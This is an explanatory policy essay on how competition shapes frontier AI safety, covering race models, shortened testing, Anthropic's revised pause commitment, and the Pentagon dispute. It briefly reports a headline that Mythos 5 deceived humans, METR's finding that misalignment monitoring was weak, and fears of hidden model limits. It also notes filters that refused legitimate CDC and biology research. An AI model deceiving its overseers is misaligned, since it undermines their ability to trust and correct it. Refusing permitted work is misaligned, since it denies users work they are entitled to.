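A *common rule* is a limit that binds every competing developer at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more such a rule could achieve than one company's restraint. In the model, three identical labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial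 prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the whole race and calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, the delay must cut it by 0.25 percentage points to compensate the labs for receiving their money a month later. A racing lab needs a cut of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the required cut to 0.75 points, and the risk of losing the prize to a rival adds another 7.5.

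In the main scenario, racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 5.8% chance. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows about 2,900-fold over those 69 months, which makes the 0.06% share less drastic than it sounds. A common rule that could delay the finish by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

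Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the pull of the prize so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. The model calculates the 69 months and the 5.8% from these inputs and others, such as how quickly safety researchers learn, so none of these figures is a measurement. If the race starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

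One lab's restraint achieves much less. The table compares it with a common rule that holds all three labs to the same research share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

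Even so, restraint by one lab in three achieves over a quarter of the benefit and cuts the chance of catastrophe by up to 18 percentage points. The rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35% in the top row. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response to slight restraint. The restrained lab gives up most of its chance at the prize, so a voluntary promise to go this slowly would not last.

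Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would still gain as much from arriving early, and they would raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule would lower the risk to 4.1%.

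In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the labs would speed up and it would fall only to 66%. Researchers looked for the same kind of partial offset among drivers with seat belts. The model probably exaggerates the reaction because it leaves out the revenue customers bring in during the race. This allows a lab to spend 75% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety, with none left for customers.

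In the model, transparency can also work as well as a common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the rule. Real labs publish late and keep some results secret. Gan also doesn't account for findings reaching foreign competitors, as they do in practice.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

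In each of these models, there are conditions under which developers acting separately take more risk than they would choose together. They do so mainly because of the reward for staying ahead, so a policy that limits what a developer can gain by hurrying tends to achieve more than one that leaves this reward in place, such as an audit or a small fine.

More competitors usually increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Breaking up large AI companies could therefore increase the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own skill, enmity is low and skill matters a great deal. Weak teams then take the risks,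 and they are less likely to win when they have more rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and the weight of skill at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

The models disagree about whether greater danger makes developers more careful. It does in both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models. But when they consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone stops developing it, a higher constant level of danger prolongs the race, because firms that may not survive anyway have less to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Waiting doesn't protect a player from a catastrophe that its rival causes, so greater danger leads players to rush under a wider range of conditions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the outcome for two countries depends on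 both the size of the risk and the gap in their capabilities. Under some combinations they race, while under others both would rather pause but need to trust each other.

Limits on resources can also raise or lower risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A cap on each firm's computing power would therefore delay AGI, but could make it either safer or more dangerous.

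In Gan's model, even a speed limit that applies to every lab can raise the total hazard. This happens if safety researchers learn nothing during the delay, because the labs then spend more months running models that are already dangerous.

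## What has commercial competition done to safety testing and commitments?

In most of the race models, developers take less care when a rival is close. The evidence on real companies is patchier, and much of it comes from unnamed employees talking to reporters. Published policies, leaked emails and filings that investors can sue over are stronger evidence.

### The chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023

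OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA the year before but had not released it to the general public, partly because it feared that the chatbot's mistakes would hurt the company's reputation. In early February 2023, Google and Microsoft announced competing chatbots within a day of each other.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats against some users and a declaration of love for a *New York Times* columnist. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because the problems arose mostly in long ones. A few more weeks of testing before launch might well have revealed these problems.

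The best evidence of motive is an internal email that Grant and Weise quoted in the *New York Times* in April 2023. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Grant and Weise also reported that two Google reviewers advised against releasing the chatbot Bard, and that their director removed this advice from their assessment. The director said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions.

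OpenAI did not rush GPT-4, its strongest model, which was still in testing at the height of the race to release chatbots. It finished training the model in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and says it spent six months of that time making it safer and testing it.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Later models seem to have had less time for safety testing. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Its sources were mostly anonymous, and one complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

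In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, again from unnamed sources, that some testers now had days to check a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. The sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said automated tests let it balance speed and thoroughness well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in "a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have brought out stronger abilities. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) noted that OpenAI's revised safety framework, published the same week, relied more heavily on automated tests to speed up product development. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being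 nearly careful enough". His essay, which thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, puts much of the blame on company culture, which new rules alone would not repair.

The named sources support the claim that testing got faster, but the evidence that competitors were the reason comes mainly from the anonymous sources.

### Clauses about careless rivals

The same OpenAI framework contains a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company sets itself four conditions. It must

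- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- announce publicly that it is making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under the previous version of its safety framework, OpenAI had promised to release nothing above "medium risk". In May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

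Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, like OpenAI, indicated in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Some of these frameworks let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a criminal who can already get help from one chatbot gains little from a second.

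Even if that is true of each decision, the decisions can be harmful in combination. For example, a careless developer's model might raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 10 percentage points. If four careful developers then relaxed their safeguards in turn, each might add only one point, because most attackers would already be using the first model, for a total increase of 14 points. If the first developer later repaired its model, attackers could switch to any of the other four, so the danger would fall much less than if those developers had kept their safeguards. OpenAI's fourth condition limits how far it can relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, but does not require it to restore them afterwards.

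### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, promising not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that would grow stricter as models became more capable. The changelog in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since the original. The table gives the five that bear most on testing and commitments.

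| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Longest gap between full evaluations rises from three months of improvements to six | The shorter gap favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threat is many users getting round the safeguards |
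| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever competitors do | One careful company stopping alone could make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | AI-driven research counts as "dramatic acceleration" only if overall progress speeds up | The threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement |

Only the February 2026 reason is about competitors. But companies choose which reasons to publish, and the timing of the May 2025 change is suspicious. It came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out at the time that the company had also not met its 2023 promise to define Level 4 first. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

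Anthropic argued in February 2026 that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that a company statement also cited the lack of effective regulation.

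The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also ties some promises to what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and clearly nobody else is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
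- If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against careless competitors, which is when a promise to delay would matter most and the company would lose most by keeping it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors, must both approve the risk report.

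The person who led the rewrite defended it on the forum LessWrong in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post accepted, however, that Anthropic had allowed people to think otherwise. A critic in the post's discussion replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitments as depending on other companies, and that the policy could have said so if they did.

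The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic had given up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than break them silently later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes an initially negative reaction that later softened. It notes that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

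The loss may soon become real. Thezvi reports that after METR's November 2026 study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Even if Cotra is right, the policy would require Anthropic to delay only if it was clearly ahead or its competitors were careful.

### What METR made of the risk report

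The risk reports were meant to make up for some of the lost commitment, so their quality matters. METR reviewed part of the first report, from February 2026, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards (METR 2026), which suggests that outside review had some effect.

In the second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from *misalignment* (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*.

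METR published its review of that rating on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

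METR did not blame competition for these weaknesses. But a judgement that relies on limited capabilities has to be made again whenever capabilities grow, and competition makes them grow faster.

### The share sale

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November. The filing is useful because companies must warn investors about facts they might prefer to leave out of a policy announcement. But they also tend to list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning does not show that the danger is likely.

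Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This shows that customers move to new models quickly, but to estimate what extra testing costs, we would need to know how many would leave if the next model came three months late.

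In an earlier draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). The company also said that safety work was resource-intensive and that its financial returns were unclear. It had separately disclosed that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. In the final filing, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

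thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails to use AI to build better AI. The company has agreed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however business goes. On the other hand, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a delay of a few months would not have bankrupted it.

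Anthropic's public shareholders will have little chance to demand faster releases. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that investors therefore have no say in how the company is run. The arrangement protects the founders from shareholder pressure whether they choose caution or ambition, so outsiders have to trust them to choose well. Share prices can still influence the founders, since the company may need to raise more money and many of its staff own stock.

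### When caution cost money

Companies sometimes hold back products they could sell, despite competition. Anthropic delayed Mythos, giving up some of its lead. In late September 2026, OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, over safety concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month.

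Amodei gives further examples in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He says Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons block a good deal of legitimate research, and that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to biologists. Amodei is not a neutral source, but companies rarely make up reasons for customers to go elsewhere.

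Safety can also attract customers. Amodei has said that business customers want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). But while customers will pay for safety that protects them, they have little reason to pay for safety that protects strangers. A bank wants a model that follows instructions, for example, while a biologist only loses time when a weapons filter blocks a harmless question. Competition should therefore improve the safety that protects customers and erode the safety that protects everyone else, which is more relevant to catastrophe.

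Calvin's list includes the dropped pause commitment. Amodei defends dropping it as necessary flexibility, and argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He may be right, but his argument also gives the company a safety reason to keep up with competitors whatever they do. Ten days after calling for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. In June it had said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic sorta calls for pause on AI development*.

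### Drug deadlines and emissions tests

Other industries offer better data on how time pressure and competition affect safety checks. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has worked to target dates for deciding on new drugs, in return for fees from drug companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered just before these dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning.

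Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the underlying data, and Carpenter and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after corrections. Difficult drugs may also take longest to review and so end up close to the deadline, though some would have missed it and been counted in the comparison group.

The pressure in this study came from a government timetable and fell on the regulator, so the study is not direct evidence about competition. But a fixed launch date could affect an AI company's testers in the same way. A tester who has found nothing conclusive by the last week has to choose between approving the product and delaying it.

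In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied the effect of competition using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 US testing stations. Drivers choose the station and want their car to pass, while rules limit how far stations can compete on price. Although leniency was illegal, stations with more competitors nearby passed cars more often. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

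The study has two parallels in AI. One is the biologist who moves to a company with a weaker filter. The other is the outside auditor who writes a harsh report and may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

### Would testing have been longer with fewer rivals?

Google's chatbot releases come closest to a before-and-after test of the effect of competition. Google kept LaMDA from the public while no competitor had a popular chatbot, then rushed to release Bard after ChatGPT became popular. But ChatGPT also showed Google how many people wanted a chatbot, and a company with no competitors might have rushed to meet that demand too.

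OpenAI's shift from months of testing to days is harder to interpret. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models and needed new tests, many of which OpenAI could reuse or automate for later models. Testers can also start on early versions, so the last week before launch may be the end of a longer process. Even a developer with no rivals would have reasons to launch quickly, such as computing bills and waiting customers.

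Competition probably shortened some tests, given Schillace's email and the agreement among OpenAI's unnamed critics, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence that it affected commitments is stronger, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason for no longer promising to pause alone. It is unclear whether either change has led to more harm, since a shorter test may miss nothing and a company may be careful without promising to be.

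Developers already hold most of the data needed to study whether competition shortens safety testing. For each model, researchers would need the date the final version was ready, the start and end of each test, the staff time and computing power it used, any tests the company dropped, and every change to the planned launch date. They could then check whether tests under way at other companies got shorter in the weeks after a competitor launched a model without warning. If so, competition would be the most likely cause. Researchers could also compare later incidents, as Carpenter and colleagues did for drugs, to see whether the lost testing time mattered.

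Delays by competitors are just as informative. When OpenAI stopped the GPT-6.1 Astra launch, other developers unexpectedly had a chance to test for longer, and their records for October 2026 would show whether they did.

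## Can government buyers weaken the safeguards on AI models?

Competition between developers gives large customers leverage. If one developer refuses a contract term, the customer can go to another that accepts it. A government can also shut out the developer that refused. Governments could use this leverage to make AI models safer, or to remove limits that developers had set for safety reasons.

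Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer bans certain military uses of its model and expects that dropping the ban would cost it $300m a year in lost staff and customers. If the defence ministry threatens to cancel its own $100m contract, the developer keeps the ban. If the ministry also stops contractors from using the model in military work, the developer loses another $150m and still keeps the ban. But if the ministry makes contractors stop buying from the developer altogether, costing it $1bn, the developer loses less by giving in. Rival developers who see the penalty may drop similar limits before anyone asks them to.

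### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the terms for military use were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200m.

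That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

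The department's spokesman said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Those uses were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department and Anthropic disagreed mainly over who had the right to decide which uses to allow.

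Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a *supply-chain risk* if it refused, and to cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was proposing to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

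Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations in March were narrower, covering the department's systems and contractors' work for the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael described Anthropic as hostile in an official memo on 2 March. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing.

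### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes the order). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic was not one.

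The challenge under the other law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas also rejected the claim about speech. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department kept giving it work until it refused the contract term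 (passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced limits officials disliked, even if the limits were lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects it to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do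 for it. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### When the supplier is the risk

An army that relies on an AI model has good reason to ask who can change it. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He later said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. If Anthropic did propose that, it would be a poor arrangement for combat.

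Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has deployed it. It also cannot see the military's prompts. According to an Anthropic filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government then argued instead that Anthropic might build hidden limits into a future model before delivering it, and that the department's tests might miss them. Katsas found this fear reasonable. Thayer (2026) also defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military by reserving control over lawful uses.

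The revised argument is stronger, since no set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The argument is a better reason to improve testing and use more than one supplier than to single out Anthropic.

The designation could make the military's problem worse. Anthropic warned the military that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular job. If suppliers learn that they can lose the military's business by giving such warnings, they have a reason to withhold them, and the military could end up relying on models that fail in action. The designation would then have contributed to the kind of failure the department said it was trying to prevent. There is no public evidence that any supplier has withheld a warning for this reason.

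### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also lists technical protections: OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and does not supply versions with the "guardrails off". The company names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Amodei called the protections "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

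OpenAI says it can run and update the filters on its models while the military uses them. That gives it more ongoing control than Anthropic had over Claude, but in his memo, Michael treated such control as a reason to exclude a supplier.

Google signed a more permissive deal in April 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives some of the reported wording. The table compares the three sets of terms, with Anthropic's as they were before the dispute.

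| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | Any use the military usage policy did not restrict | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Banned by contract | Named as red lines | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful decisions |
| Technical filters | A monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not block them | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

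xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also agreed to terms similar to Google's, Fortune (2026) reports. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the Google deal. But Google did not accept all the military work on offer. In February it withdrew from a $100m contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

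There is no public evidence that any developer removed a working technical safeguard because of this pressure. Google's promise to adjust its filters comes closest, but it is not known whether the government has asked for a change or what Google would do if it did. Before the dispute began, Anthropic's military model already lacked a filter that could block prompts. The military has, however, shed the firmest contractual ban on two uses, because it is replacing the supplier that insisted on it.

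The effect on other developers is also hard to isolate, because they may have accepted the Pentagon's terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic, or because they wanted the work and had no objection. Refusing has not ruined Anthropic. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), but the appeals court noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Defence deals carry commercial risks too, since some consumers boycott developers that sign them.

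### Limits on use and technical safety

A usage limit restricts what a customer may do with a model, while a technical safeguard changes what the model does or catches dangerous requests. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. Deleting them would not have changed the model, so it would have been no easier to steal and no more likely to pursue its own goals.

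Removing a usage limit can still put more people in danger. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare kept a model the company considered unreliable away from a task where mistakes kill people. Without the ban, the same flaws in the model could do far more harm.

The appeals ruling could also affect technical safeguards. According to the National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. A developer that wants military contracts therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse less, whatever its contract says about how they may be used.

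Reducing a model's refusals is not always dangerous. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A filter that stops government scientists from studying a disease probably protects nobody. The risk is greater if a developer loosens the safeguards on the version it sells to everyone because maintaining two versions is expensive, or if someone steals the version with looser safeguards.

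### Airbags and AI tests

Government purchasing has also made products safer. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration, which buys cars for US federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags. American carmakers had stopped offering airbags in the 1970s and doubted that the public would pay for them. The order gave Ford a guaranteed buyer and experience of making and fitting airbags. Airbags also spread because of a 1984 federal rule that pushed carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts.

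The Pentagon already makes some demands of this kind for AI. Before it approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, so it cannot choose the questions. The Senate is also considering a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

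Civilian agencies have broader written rules. In April 2025 the White House's budget office told them, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. An agency must stop using a system that falls short unless the agency grants a waiver. In December 2025 the office issued a second memorandum, M-26-04, directing agencies to get documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from suppliers of language models. That memorandum is mainly meant to ensure political neutrality, so it does little about catastrophic risk. The testing rules in M-25-21 do not cover national security systems, the systems at issue in the Anthropic dispute.

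### What to look for in a contract

The airbag order specified a feature that anyone could check, and Ford knew what it had to deliver. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't set a level of safety. The military could keep the clause and also require a minimum level of safety, for example a minimum score on reliability tests before it uses a model to select targets.

Governments, like the business customers of AI companies, are most willing to pay for safety that protects them. The US government bought Ford Tempos with airbags, for example, and federal employees drove those cars. Safeguards for people under surveillance would probably have to come from a law.

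A supplier's promise to adjust a model's filters at the government's request is safer if the request must be in writing, the change applies only to the military's version, and the changed model is tested again before anyone uses it. OpenAI's contract lets the company decide on such changes, while Google's reported terms give the government more say. Neither contract guarantees an independent check, but officials could require one without giving the supplier a veto over military operations.

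A supplier can safely admit that its model is unfit for a task if the most it can lose is that work. Hegseth's original announcement threatened Anthropic's business with every company that sells to the US military, including business that had nothing to do with defence. A contract could instead require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses and protect them from exclusion for doing so. The department would still be free to buy a different model for the job.

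## Do public warnings and campaigns slow developers or spur them on?

Campaigners have no contracts to cancel. They try to persuade companies and governments that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. A campaign could achieve the opposite in four ways:

- It could advertise the technology. Anyone who hears that AI might become powerful enough to end humanity also hears that it might become very powerful, which interests investors and armies.
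- It could prompt worried people to found their own labs, because they expect to build AI more carefully than whoever is building it now.
- It could drive safety-minded staff or customers away from the companies that respond to criticism, leaving less careful people to do the work.
- It could provoke opponents into blocking rules that might otherwise have passed.

### Worried founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had spent years warning about superintelligent AI and whose institute ran a conference about it. Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build general AI, but people who worried about it helped them find funding.

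The link is more direct for OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk, who had been issuing similar warnings. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public, along with one from 2016 in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

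In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it, because Altman thinks it is safer for advanced AI to arrive early and develop gradually. If he is right, Yudkowsky's warnings sped up AI development without making it more dangerous.

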